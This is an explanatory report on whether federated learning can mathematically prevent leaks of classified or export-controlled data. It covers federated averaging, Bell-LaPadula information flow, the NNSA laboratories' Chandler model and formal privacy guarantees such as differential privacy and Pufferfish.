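# Can federated learning mathematically prevent leaks of classified or controlled information?

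## How federated learning works when data cannot be pooled

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold but cannot pool. Each party (a "site" from here on) trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back the changed copy, and a coordinator merges the copies into one. Google engineers developed the method around 2016 so that phone keyboards could improve without uploading what people typed. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes how institutions with larger datasets later adopted it too. The method appeals to an organisation with classified or export-controlled data because the records never leave its premises.

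Keeping data at each site does not by itself provide a mathematical guarantee against leaks. Each site computes an update (gradients or changed weights) from its records and sends it out, and that update can reveal the records. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimization in machine learning, calls the protection "leaky" because a curious collector can extract whole training examples from an update. Any guarantee has to come from additional methods, which offer different guarantees against different observers. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, protects a site against the party that computes the sum, but it does not limit what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training to limit what anyone who sees the result can infer about one protected unit, such as a document or a person. Its protection is much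 weaker for a secret that appears across thousands of related documents.

Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, observe that many privacy techniques exist, but problems arise when people assume that guarantees about different secrets and different observers combine into a single guarantee. The fact that a system uses federated learning therefore shows little about its privacy guarantees, a point Daly and colleagues make about their own field. The term no longer even means that data stays where it was collected. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a newer design in which users' devices upload encrypted training data to a server, where training happens inside trusted hardware that the operator cannot look into.

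### One round of federated averaging

Most federated systems run some variant of federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues set out in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The party or protocol that does the merging is the aggregator, and the merged result is the global model. A round goes like this:

1. The aggregator sends the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called weights, to the sites.
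2. Each site *k* trains the model on its own data by repeating the step w^k ← w^k − η∇F_k(w^k). Here F_k is the model's error on that site's data, the gradient ∇F_k is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A site with n_k examples that goes through them E times in batches of B takes E·n_k/B such steps.
3. Each site returns its changed weights, or the difference between those and the weights it received.
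4. The aggregator averages what comes back, counting each site in proportion to its data: w_new = Σ (n_k/n)·w^k, where n is the total number of examples.
5. The new global model goes out, and the next round begins.

Suppose three sites hold 100, 300 and 600 documents, and local training sets one weight to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.45 respectively. The new global value is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.44. Training a large language model this way means repeating this sum for billions of weights.

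Exchanging "only weights", as descriptions of such systems often put it, can still expose a site's gradient. If a site takes just one step over all its data, the weights it returns differ from the weights it received by exactly the learning rate η times the gradient, so anyone who has both versions and knows η can calculate the gradient. With many local steps, the difference becomes a sum of gradients taken at different weights, which is harder to interpret, but there is no proof that it is safe.

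Several things cross a site's boundary in every round, and the weights are only the largest of them.

| What crosses | Direction | What it may carry |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | Aggregator to sites | Traces of every other site's data from earlier rounds |
| Update | Site to aggregator | Traces of that site's data |
| Example count n_k | Site to aggregator | The size of the holding |
| Metrics, such as test error | Site to aggregator | How familiar the site's data already is to the model |
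| Connections, timing, job status | Both ways | Who took part, when, and for how long |

The table includes timing because, as Kotevska and colleagues point out, it can let other participants infer whether an institution contributed in a given period. For a weapons programme or an intelligence unit, that fact alone may be sensitive.

A model update can be much larger than the text used to produce it, so its size does not prevent it from containing secrets either. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) gives the size of one copy of a 70-billion-weight model as about 130 gigabytes. (The slides label this 32-bit storage, but 70 billion weights at four bytes each would take 280 gigabytes; the figure fits two-byte weights.) One laboratory's share of the real data in that project was about 150 million tokens, or word fragments, which is some 600 megabytes of text at four characters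 per token. A single update to the whole model would be roughly two hundred times as large as that text.

### Levels, compartments and the upward-flow rule

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on whether its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know, meaning that their duties require that particular information. For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments, which are bodies of information open only to people approved for them, whatever their general clearance. The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon design information as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, without anyone having to mark it.

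Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gives an example in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, even though they may be classified at the same level as the reports on Iraq. If every analyst's AI assistant has learned everything the agency knows, Raymond said, "Compartmentalization goes out the window".

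Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. The Pentagon rates its computing environments partly by whether they handle CUI or classified data. Impact Level 5 is the highest rating for CUI, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Level 6 covers secret data, and "Level 7" is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

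Export-controlled technical data is a separate category that overlaps with the others. It covers the information someone would need to design, build, operate or repair controlled items. State Department rules cover military items, and Commerce Department rules cover goods with both civilian and military uses. Nationality matters as well as clearance, because showing a controlled drawing to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export and may need a licence. A federation that handles no classified data could therefore still break the law if a foreign national at one of its sites sees controlled data without a required licence.

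In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the MITRE Corporation, turned the military's rules for classified documents into mathematics. In their model every document and every user carries a label made of a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Users may read only what their own label dominates ("no read up"), and may write only to places whose label dominates theirs ("no write down"). Together the two conditions mean that information can flow from label *a* to label *b* only if

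level(a) ≤ level(b) and compartments(a) ⊆ compartments(b).

Information may move only to an equal or higher label. Two labels can also be incomparable. Neither (Secret, {Iraq}) nor (Secret, {China}) dominates the other, so information may not move between them in either direction, and anything computed from both must carry the label (Secret, {Iraq, China}).

Ordinary federated averaging between different compartments violates the upward-flow rule if a model's weights count as carrying the data that shaped them, though the legal status of weights is far from settled. For example, one site might hold the Iraq compartment and another the China compartment, while the aggregator runs at the combined label. The rule permits the sites to send their updates up to the aggregator. The resulting average depends on both bodies of data, so it takes the combined label, and the rule forbids sending it back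 down to the sites. The violation therefore occurs in every round of training, before anyone has released anything.

The Bell-LaPadula model allows "trusted" processes to write information to a lower classification level if someone has examined them and vouched that they do not pass secrets along. Running a federation across compartments in effect requires that exemption, and the mathematical guarantees are grounds for granting or refusing it. If all the sites carry the same label, they need no exemption, but the finished model might still leak information to the people who use it.

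The labels themselves are unreliable. Hundreds of Defense Department officials can make original classification decisions, and their outdated tools lead to high error rates and frequent over-classification, according to a procurement notice cited in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). A proof about how information flows between labels cannot correct a label that was wrong to begin with. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that automates classification, to start within six months. In the same article, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security says that an adversary can piece together something sensitive from items that are each harmless. This might happen with an average over many sites' data.

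### Chandler, a model from three weapons laboratories

The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, work under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. Over about a year, they built a federated language model called Chandler as a pilot. They announced a prototype in December 2025 in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*.

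The project was a response to the limits of commercial models. Siva Rajamanickam, the project's lead at Sandia, said these models often fall short on questions relevant to the NNSA because their developers have never had the specialised data held inside the laboratories. According to Sandia National Laboratories' web page for the project, *ASC Federated Models*, the laboratories want the federated models for nuclear deterrence applications and hope to shorten modernization cycles that now last more than a decade.

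NVFlare, an open-source package from NVIDIA, coordinates the training. Its server runs on a supercomputer's login node (the shared front end), apparently at Sandia, and its clients run on login nodes at all three laboratories. Each client opens an encrypted tunnel to the server, submits a training job to its own machine's queue, and sends the resulting weights back through the tunnel. The local training mostly uses Torchtitan, a Meta library that supports both the AMD chips in Livermore's El Capitan and the NVIDIA chips at Los Alamos. The team started with Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later added a 30-billion-weight model from NVIDIA.

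Carlson, a member of the Sandia team, describes two ways to merge the clients' models. In "swarm learning", a randomly chosen client does the merging each time and the server only coordinates. In federated averaging, the server does the merging. The team chose federated averaging for the larger models because merging requires holding several copies of the model in memory at once, and the clients were short of memory. This choice also meant that one server in a known place handled each laboratory's separate weights, rather than whichever site was chosen that time.

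The team first ran a trial on unclassified papers from arXiv, a public archive of scientific preprints. They used only papers posted from January 2024 onward, so that Llama 3 could not have seen them in its original training. They split the text, about 2 billion tokens in 124,459 examples, evenly among the three laboratories. They then compared training on the pooled text, training on Sandia's third alone, and federated training over eight rounds with the same total number of steps as the pooled run. For the 8-billion-weight model, the pooled run took 45 hours, the Sandia run took 15, and the federated run took 28, though the federated figure can include time spent waiting in queues. The 70-billion-weight federated run was still under way when Carlson presented the results.

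The trial used public text so that the federated model could be compared with one trained on pooled data, which is impossible when the data cannot be pooled. Carlson's slides give running times for the comparison but no quality scores. Public text would also have allowed a safe test of how much training text an attacker could recover from the model, but neither the slides nor the laboratories' later paper reports such a test. The trial therefore showed that federated training runs across sites and on chips from different makers, but not how much the model's weights reveal about the training data.

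Executives of the Advanced Simulation and Computing program, which funds the work, permitted the exchange of weights by signing a memorandum of understanding among the three laboratories. The memorandum covers data management and the protocols for transferring weights. Jen Gaudioso, who directs the program at Sandia, called it the foundation for a larger federated effort. A memorandum can authorise the transfer and assign responsibility for it, but it cannot limit how much information the weights contain.

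Next came the move to classified machines. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, report that the workflow now runs on larger classified systems, El Capitan among them, and that the team has since used it to train models on "proprietary data" spread across the three laboratories. The wording needs some care:

- Carlson lists a second dataset as "actual data from three labs", with about 150 million tokens at Sandia in the initial set and an uneven balance between laboratories.
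- An appendix to *From Pilots to Production* mentions a "classified portion" of the work that nobody outside NNSA facilities can reproduce.
- Si Hammond of the NNSA said the agency will need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". That describes a goal.

Taken together this suggests that classified material has gone into training, but none of these sources states outright that it has.

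None of them reports a formal bound on leakage either, whether a differential-privacy figure for Chandler or a proof about what a recipient of its weights can learn. The paper states that "Federation reduces data movement but not risk" and leaves the remaining risk of sharing weights to "surrounding controls and release reviews". It also lists measuring leakage from shared weights, under realistic conditions and at this scale, as an unsolved problem. Sandia Lab News likewise described keeping the model from memorizing or replicating the shared data as future research.

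The laboratories have a serious case for federated training. Their data is not on the internet, so no outside developer will build the model they need. They cannot easily share the data with each other, though all three would benefit from the knowledge in it. They already own the computers. Hammond called federated training "a critical tool" for building the capability cost-effectively and securely. Rajamanickam was still presenting the work publicly in 2026. *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (Sandia Lab News, 2026) pictured that talk, which was on secure NNSA data.

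The best published evidence that federation improves model quality comes from a related project that Kotevska and colleagues describe in the same paper. Four Department of Energy supercomputers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on public chemistry data, with a different branch of chemistry at each facility. Over eight rounds, the error on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model outperformed every facility's own model. This supports the claim that a federated model can combine specialised knowledge from sites that never exchange records. The same ability makes leakage hard to rule out, because a model that has learned from one site's records can reveal some of that information to another site.

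The team demonstrated that training works without moving the files, which is a narrower result than the claim in Sandia News' *AI and Computing* that the prototype proves a shared model is possible "while protecting data held by each laboratory". Chandler is also about the easiest case to design for, because its three laboratories are under one agency and share one agreement. If everyone who can reach the model were approved for all three laboratories' data, the upward-flow rule would be satisfied without any mathematics. A federation whose members may not see each other's secrets does not have that option.

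### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

A Defense Department plan raises the same problem without federation. In early 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that, until then, models on classified networks could read such data to answer questions but were not trained on it. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The official said the department would first test how well models do with unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery.

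These arrangements guard the data centre against outsiders and, for the most part, against the companies. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, sees less danger of secrets reaching the public than of their reaching colleagues who lack the right clearance. If the whole department shares one model, those colleagues could draw out information that the model learned from documents they may not open.

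The scale of military use makes this a practical worry. DefenseScoop reported on May 1, 2026, that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, in its first five months. The same day, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its secret and higher networks, and the list grew to eight companies within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). By September, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other vendors' models, its technology chief told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Reporting through the autumn of 2026 shows several companies' models deployed on classified networks but gives no sign that training on classified data has begun.

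In the meantime, agencies rely on retrieval. The documents stay in a secure library, and a search step gives the model only those the user may read. German describes how this keeps compartments intact when an Iraq analyst's library holds no classified documents on China and the model never trained on any, so a question about China reveals no classified information. The system checks access for each user and document when a question is asked, which is much easier to reason about than what a model's weights have absorbed. But retrieval can only give people what they were already allowed to open. Carlson cites this limit as a reason for federated training, since laboratories that cannot readily share documents can put little in a shared library. Federated training is meant to let one laboratory's staff benefit from what another laboratory knows, so some information has to pass between them.

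## Stating exactly what must not leak, and to whom

The sites in a federation have to exchange some information, so a claim that the federation "does not leak" is either false or incomplete. *Privacy Foundations* (Kotevska et al.) lists six things a checkable claim must name: the asset that must stay secret, the observer who must not learn it, the channel through which that observer might learn it, the permitted disclosure, the guarantee, and the evidence for the guarantee.

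### A claim in six parts

Suppose the Iraq and China sites from the earlier example get permission to train a shared model. One claim about that model might read like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Asset | The contents of any single report in the China compartment |
| Observer | An analyst at the Iraq site who keeps a copy of every round's global model |
| Channel | The weights of those models, and anything the analyst can compute from them |
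| Permitted disclosure | Patterns common to many reports, such as vocabulary, format and general background |
| Guarantee | Differential privacy with epsilon 1 per report, over the whole training run |
| Evidence | A proof for the training algorithm, a log of the privacy loss in each round, and a signed record of the software that ran |

The claim does not cover the aggregator, which may see the China site's update before any averaging, or when the China site connects. It also gives little protection to a human source whose information appears in forty reports, because the asset it protects is a single report. Each of these needs its own claim, probably with a different guarantee.

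The permitted disclosure is the part people most often omit, and it may be the hardest to specify for classified work. A hospital consortium can usually say that patterns across thousands of patients can be shared but individual patients' data cannot. In a weapons laboratory, the pattern across many tests may be the most sensitive information in the archive. If "general background" about the China compartment is itself classified, the claim in the table permits a disclosure it should prevent.

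Kotevska and colleagues suggest keeping all the claims in a register, and they fill one in for an imaginary consortium of a national laboratory, a university, a hospital and a company. One row covers the hospital's update. The observer is a server that follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives, the permitted disclosure is only the average, and the guarantee is secure aggregation. Another row covers whether the hospital took part at all, and the guarantee listed there is a target that nobody has deployed. Recording the missing guarantee is useful because it shows a known risk to the person who has to sign.

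Privacy claims that each hold for one channel can fail when an observer combines channels. In the imaginary consortium, the hospital's raw records never leave a protected computing environment, the server cannot see its update, and the released model passes its tests. A partner could still combine the released model with the public membership list and the timing of rounds, and infer that the hospital took part in a given period. An observer's view is everything that observer can see, V = V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ …, and limiting what can be learned from each part does not limit what can be learned from all of them together to the same degree. For example, if one channel carries a random number and another carries the secret plus that number, neither alone is enough to learn anything about the secret, but anyone who sees both can recover it by subtraction. A register also omits any channel that nobody thought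 to list.

Mathematics can supply only the guarantee. Four kinds matter for federated training, each suited to a different observer or secret.

### Noninterference

The strictest guarantee comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing that the first group does changes what the second group sees. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted, and let out_u(w) be what user *u* sees at the end. Then G does not interfere with G′ if

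out_u(w) = out_u(P_G(w)) for every *w* and every *u* in G′.

The users in G′ would see exactly the same thing if G had never touched the system.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapt the definition to trained models. They divide the training data into domains, much like compartments, and give each user a list *a* of the domains that user may see. Let D and D′ be two versions of the training data that are identical in every domain on the list but may differ anywhere else. The model satisfies noninterference for that user if, for every query *x* and every such pair,

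M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x),

where each side is the full probability distribution over outputs. An analyst cleared only for Iraq must get the same answers with the same probabilities whatever the China reports contained.

Goguen and Meseguer state that their definition of noninterference does not stop a user from inferring unauthorised information from authorised information, which they call the aggregation problem. For example, noninterference still holds if an analyst learns of a Chinese programme by piecing together clues in the Iraq reports.

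They also objected to the exemption for "trusted" processes. They thought it needlessly dangerous to let any component take arbitrary actions, and wanted a precise policy for each component and a proof that the component follows it. In a federation across compartments, the aggregator should therefore have a stated limit on what it may do, rather than being trusted in general.

### Simulation-based security

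Cryptographers define what must stay private when parties compute something together without showing each other their inputs. Informally, the parties learn nothing about each other's values except what they can deduce from the output (Dwork and Naor, 2010, *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*).

The formal version relies on an imaginary forger. Let each site *i* hold an input x_i, and let f(x) be the output that the sites agreed to compute, such as the weighted average of their updates. Let C be a coalition of parties who pool what they see. The protocol is secure against C if there is an efficient program Sim for which

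Sim(x_C, f(x)) ≈ View_C(x) for all inputs *x*.

The right-hand side is everything the coalition saw during the protocol. The left-hand side is a forgery that Sim produces using only the coalition's own inputs and the agreed output. The sign ≈ means no efficient test can tell the two apart. If the coalition could have forged the whole transcript by itself, it learned nothing from the transcript beyond the output. This form covers parties who follow the protocol and study what they receive, but covering parties who cheat requires a more elaborate version. Because the guarantee is limited to efficient tests, in most protocols it also depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

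Simulation-based security does not limit what the agreed output reveals, and that output can reveal the private inputs. Suppose two sites average their updates with equal weight, using a protocol that satisfies the definition perfectly. Each site can double the average, subtract its own update, and recover the other's exactly. Dwork and Naor call the guarantee "meaningless" when the function itself gives the inputs away. Simulation-based security therefore protects far better against the aggregator or a wiretapper than against a site that receives the finished model.

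### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the output reveals. A randomised procedure K satisfies it with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible outputs and every two datasets D₁ and D₂ where one is the other plus a single element,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

In federated training, K is the whole training run and its output is everything the observer receives. The "single element" by which the two datasets differ is the protected unit, which may be one report or a site's entire archive. The same ε gives a far stronger guarantee when the unit is the entire archive.

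Dwork and Naor stress that differential privacy's guarantee is relative. A damaging disclosure may still happen, but it would have been almost as likely without a given element of the data. At ε = 0 it must be equally likely with or without that element, and Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) observe in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that differential privacy then becomes identical to noninterference.

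Most practical training uses a looser version that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. Kifer and Machanavajjhala point out in *Pufferfish* that with *n* records and δ = 1/*n*, a program could publish one randomly chosen record in full and still satisfy the definition. They know of no proposed algorithm that does this on purpose, but for an archive of 100,000 reports, a δ of 0.00001 would permit the release of one complete report on every run. The guarantee therefore means little unless δ is far below 1/*n*.

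If a secret depends on *c* elements together, the guarantee weakens quickly, because the factor e^ε becomes e^(cε). The Reddit communities that Tiwari and colleagues used as domains held between 3,000 and 900,000 text samples each. Even with ε as small as 0.01 per sample, the factor for the smallest community would be e^30, or about ten trillion. A per-document guarantee is therefore almost meaningless for a whole compartment. Dwork and Naor regard this as intended, because the method is meant for publishing facts about large groups.

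### Reading epsilon as a limit on odds

Epsilon is easier to judge as a limit on how far an observer's odds can move. Suppose that before seeing the model, an observer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular report was in the training data. The odds are 1 to 999. Kifer and Machanavajjhala show that, under a condition discussed below, seeing the output can multiply or divide the odds by at most e^ε:

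posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds.

The odds rise to at most 2.718/999 (a probability of about 0.27%) with ε = 1, and to at most 2,981/999 (about 75%) with ε = 8. The table also includes an observer who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely.

| Epsilon | Odds multiply by at most | Starting from 0.1%, at most | Starting from 50%, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
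| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 12.9% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 75% | 99.97% |

These figures are for pure differential privacy, where δ is zero. They are upper bounds, and an actual attack may fall well below them. But an upper bound of 75% does not prove that a determined observer will stay in doubt.

The table also covers secrets that span several documents. If eight reports all record the same covert meeting, and the training run has ε = 1 per report, the limit for the eight together is e^8. An observer who initially put the probability of the meeting at 0.1% could in principle reach 75%, even though the run is documented as ε = 1.

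Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that differential privacy keeps the odds within a factor of e^ε for exactly those observers who regard the records as independent of one another. If an observer knows that records are related, some differentially private procedures reveal enough to move the odds by more than that factor.

Tschantz and colleagues reply that differential privacy does not need to assume that entries are independent. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease, so Byron's answer carries information about Ada. If someone altered only Ada's survey entry, the probability of any given result would change by at most a factor of e^ε. If someone could alter Ada's genes, Byron's entry might change too, and the factor could be as large as e^(2ε). Differential privacy always limits how much Pr[output | do(Dᵢ = d)] can change with *d*, where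 "do" means setting the entry directly. It limits the ordinary conditional probability Pr[output | Dᵢ = d] only when the entries are independent. Differential privacy therefore limits the effect of Ada's own entry, but an observer can still learn about her from correlated entries such as Byron's.

The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ over which question matters. A person deciding whether to join a survey cares about the effect of joining, which the causal reading addresses. A security officer wants to know whether the recipient of a model can learn a fact, and removing the original cable about a missile test does little to prevent that if three later assessments quote it. The conditional reading is therefore the relevant one for classified archives, but archives full of summaries, updates and cross-references do not satisfy its assumption. The designer can treat all the related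 documents as one protected unit, which requires more noise, or write the relationships into the definition.

### Pufferfish privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala designed Pufferfish for people who know their own data well and need a guarantee to fit it. The user supplies a list of secrets, a list of pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a set of assumptions about how the data might have come about. Each assumption is a probability distribution θ, which stands for what one possible observer believes. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every output ω, every listed pair (s, s′) and every θ on the list that leaves both secrets possible,

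Pr[M(Data) = ω | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s′, θ],

and the same with s and s′ exchanged. The odds reading then holds directly for each listed pair and each listed observer.

The designer can choose pairs that protect one fact while allowing a related one to be disclosed. In one of their examples, the designer lists "Bob has cancer" against "Bob has AIDS" but does not list "Bob is healthy" against "Bob is not healthy". An observer may then learn that Bob is ill, but not which disease he has. A laboratory could likewise list "the component uses alloy A" against "the component uses alloy B" and omit the pair about whether it worked on the component. Omitting that pair expresses mathematically the disclosure that the six-part claim permits.

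Differential privacy is a special case of Pufferfish in which the secrets are the presence and contents of each record, and the assumptions are all distributions in which records are independent. If eight reports in an archive describe one meeting, a designer could include that relationship in θ and protect the meeting itself.

A Pufferfish guarantee covers only observers whose beliefs about the data are on the designer's list. If the list contains a single θ, an observer with different beliefs may learn much more. Two Pufferfish guarantees also cannot always be combined the way two differential-privacy guarantees can, which is a problem for training that releases a new model every round. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give conditions under which some combinations work.

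Kotevska and colleagues use Pufferfish to define privacy for a site's participation. Their definition limits how well an observer can distinguish "this site contributed in these rounds" from "it did not", given everything the observer sees, including timing. They say that no deployment in their register meets the definition, and that nobody has settled which assumptions would suit a scientific consortium. This definition fits an institution's secrets best, but the methods for applying it are the least developed.

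### Why a useful shared model interferes

The upward-flow rule seems to require noninterference, which means that the Iraq site should see nothing that depends on China reports. A short proof shows that a single global model cannot provide this guarantee and still be worth sharing.

Let A be the data a recipient may see and B the data the recipient may not see. Training, which may be randomized, produces weights T(A, B), and the recipient gets those weights.

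1. Noninterference requires T(A, B) and T(A, B′) to have the same distribution for every A and every pair B, B′.
2. Let B′ be an empty file. The weights then have the same distribution as weights from training on A alone.
3. A model's score on any test depends only on its weights and on the test. The scores therefore have the same distribution too, and the model does no better on any question for having trained on B.
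4. Conversely, suppose that training on B did improve the score on some test. The recipient can run that test, and the result depends on B, so noninterference fails.

The argument does not depend on neural networks, averaging, or how the updates travelled, so better encryption cannot change its conclusion. Keeping the weights on a server and letting the recipient only ask questions does not help either, because the same steps apply to the answers.

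The Iraq analyst might never think to run the revealing test, but that is an assumption about the analyst's behaviour, not a property of the model. A better objection to requiring noninterference is that it forbids even harmless influences from B, such as a tidier way of formatting a summary, because it does not distinguish them from ruinous ones. A claim about a shared model therefore has to name a permitted disclosure.

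When differential privacy protects a whole site, the same inequality limits both what the Iraq site can find out about the China site's data and how much it can gain from that data. Suppose a model trained without the China site has a 20% chance of passing some test. The definition applies to the set of weights that would pass, so training with the China site can raise the chance to at most e^ε × 20%, which is 22% when ε is 0.1 and 54% when ε is 1. Protection and usefulness conflict less when the protected unit is one report, because the model can learn from thousands of reports together while each contributes little.

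The proof depends on the word "single". Tiwari and colleagues avoid the result with a model that takes the user's access list as an input and runs only the parts trained on data the user is allowed to see.

Several useful things survive the proof:

- **Outsiders and aggregators can stay in the dark.** They do not need the model, so keeping them ignorant costs nothing in usefulness. A wiretapper can see only encrypted traffic, and the aggregator can combine updates that it cannot read. The contents then stay secret as long as the cryptography holds, although message sizes and timing remain visible.
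- **Information can still flow upward.** Iraq and China may both send updates to an office cleared for both compartments, and people in that office may use the result. The two sites get nothing back, which removes most of their reason for taking part.
- **A named component can control the downward flow.** Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, shows how to state and prove that information passes from one domain to another only through an approved intermediary.

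Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages for a network. Message bodies must go through the encryption unit, while address headers take a bypass around it in plain text so that the network can route them. The original definition of noninterference fails here because the secret side affects what comes out. Rushby uses a modified definition, due to Haigh and Young, that forbids such an effect unless the encryption unit or the bypass acted in between. The same definition covers a downgrader, a trusted component that all information must pass through to move from Top Secret to lower levels.

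For a federation, this would let a designer prove that the China reports can reach the Iraq site only through the aggregator's release step. The proof would not establish how much information that step releases. Rushby treats what the intermediary must do as a separate problem, and in federated training that problem is the larger of the two.

### Two impossibility theorems

If a designer accepts some influence from B, two theorems rule out the broadest versions of the promise that the recipient will learn no secret from that influence.

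In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor prove that no useful database can guarantee this against people with outside knowledge. In their example, a person's exact height is secret. A database publishes the average heights of women by nationality, and an attacker knows that "Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman". The remark alone reveals little, but combined with the published average it gives her height, even if she was never in the database.

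The theorem generalises the illustration, and its premises are fairly mild:

- The output is useful, meaning that readers can learn answers from it that they could not have guessed. The answers need to be unpredictable enough to conceal a message as long as the secret.
- The data almost always contains a secret of that length.
- The output does protect the secret from anyone who has no outside knowledge.
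- The attacker may receive any piece of outside knowledge, including one that depends on the data.

The proof constructs the damaging piece of knowledge from the useful answers, *w*, and the secret, *y*. It first derives from *w* a string of bits, *r*, that looks random to anyone who has not seen the output. It then compares *r* with *y* bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and gives the attacker the result. If *y* is 1011 and *r* is 0110, the attacker gets 1101. On its own, that string is as uninformative as coin flips. But an attacker who also sees the output can work out *w*, derive *r* from it, and use *r* as the key to recover 1011.

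Dwork and Naor show that access raises the attacker's chance of finding the secret by at least 1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^(−ℓ)). Here γ is the chance that the data holds no such secret, μ is the chance of success without outside knowledge, η measures how far *r* falls short of perfect randomness, and ℓ is the secret's length in bits. With γ and μ at 1%, η at 0.1% and a 20-bit secret, that minimum is about 98 percentage points. Using error-correcting codes, they extend the proof to cases where noise makes the outputs only approximately right.

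They concede that the attacker in the proof is "arguably contrived", and nobody leaks secrets as scrambled bit strings. But remarks like the one about Terry Gross are realistic. Foreign intelligence services spend decades collecting fragments such as "the new design is slightly heavier than the old one", and a model that reveals the old design's weight lets them estimate the new one's. It is therefore impossible to guarantee limits on everything an adversary might conclude. Differential privacy instead limits only the difference that one protected unit makes to the output.

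Kifer and Machanavajjhala's "no free lunch" result starts from a different hope, that the limit on odds might hold for every observer, whatever that observer believes about the data. In the form they give in *Pufferfish*, the secrets are whether each individual's record is in the data and what it contains, and the assumptions include every possible distribution. The theorem states that a procedure M meets this standard if and only if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ and every output ω,

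e^(−ε) · Pr[M(D₂) = ω] ≤ Pr[M(D₁) = ω] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) = ω].

M would have to treat the two datasets almost alike even if they were not neighbours. For example, one could be the complete archive of a weapons laboratory and the other a blank page.

To see why, take any two different datasets. At least one record is either present in only one of them or has different contents in each. Suppose an observer is certain that the real data is one of these two datasets but doesn't know which. For this observer, learning about that record amounts to learning which dataset is real, so M must hide the whole dataset to hide the record. The standard covers every conceivable observer, including this one, and the same argument works for every pair of datasets.

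Kifer and Machanavajjhala describe the result as "a total lack of utility", which is fair when ε is small. Avoiding it requires ruling out some observers. Differential privacy considers only observers who believe the records are independent, while Pufferfish lets the designer choose which observers to consider. A federation that offers a bound on leakage has therefore assumed something about how its records are related, even if nobody wrote it down, and a reviewer should ask to see that assumption.

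### A formal proof in Isabelle

Differential privacy at ε = 0 is noninterference, so a larger ε can count as a relaxed form of noninterference. *Formalisation of Security for Federated Learning with DP and Attacker Advantage* (Kammüller, 2025) builds on this idea in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Its motivating example is an imaginary swarm of satellites that jointly learn to predict surface temperatures while some locations stay secret.

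The model reduces federated averaging to three steps: distributing the data, computing the update for one client (a site), and averaging once every client has finished. Ordinary noninterference would require observable behaviour to stay the same when a secret record changes. Kammüller instead requires that, for datasets that differ by one record, the probabilities of reaching the corresponding global models differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

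The main result is a decomposition theorem. If each client's update satisfies the bound, the averaged model does too, and the overall ε is the largest of the clients' values. An accreditor could then examine each site separately instead of analysing the whole federation.

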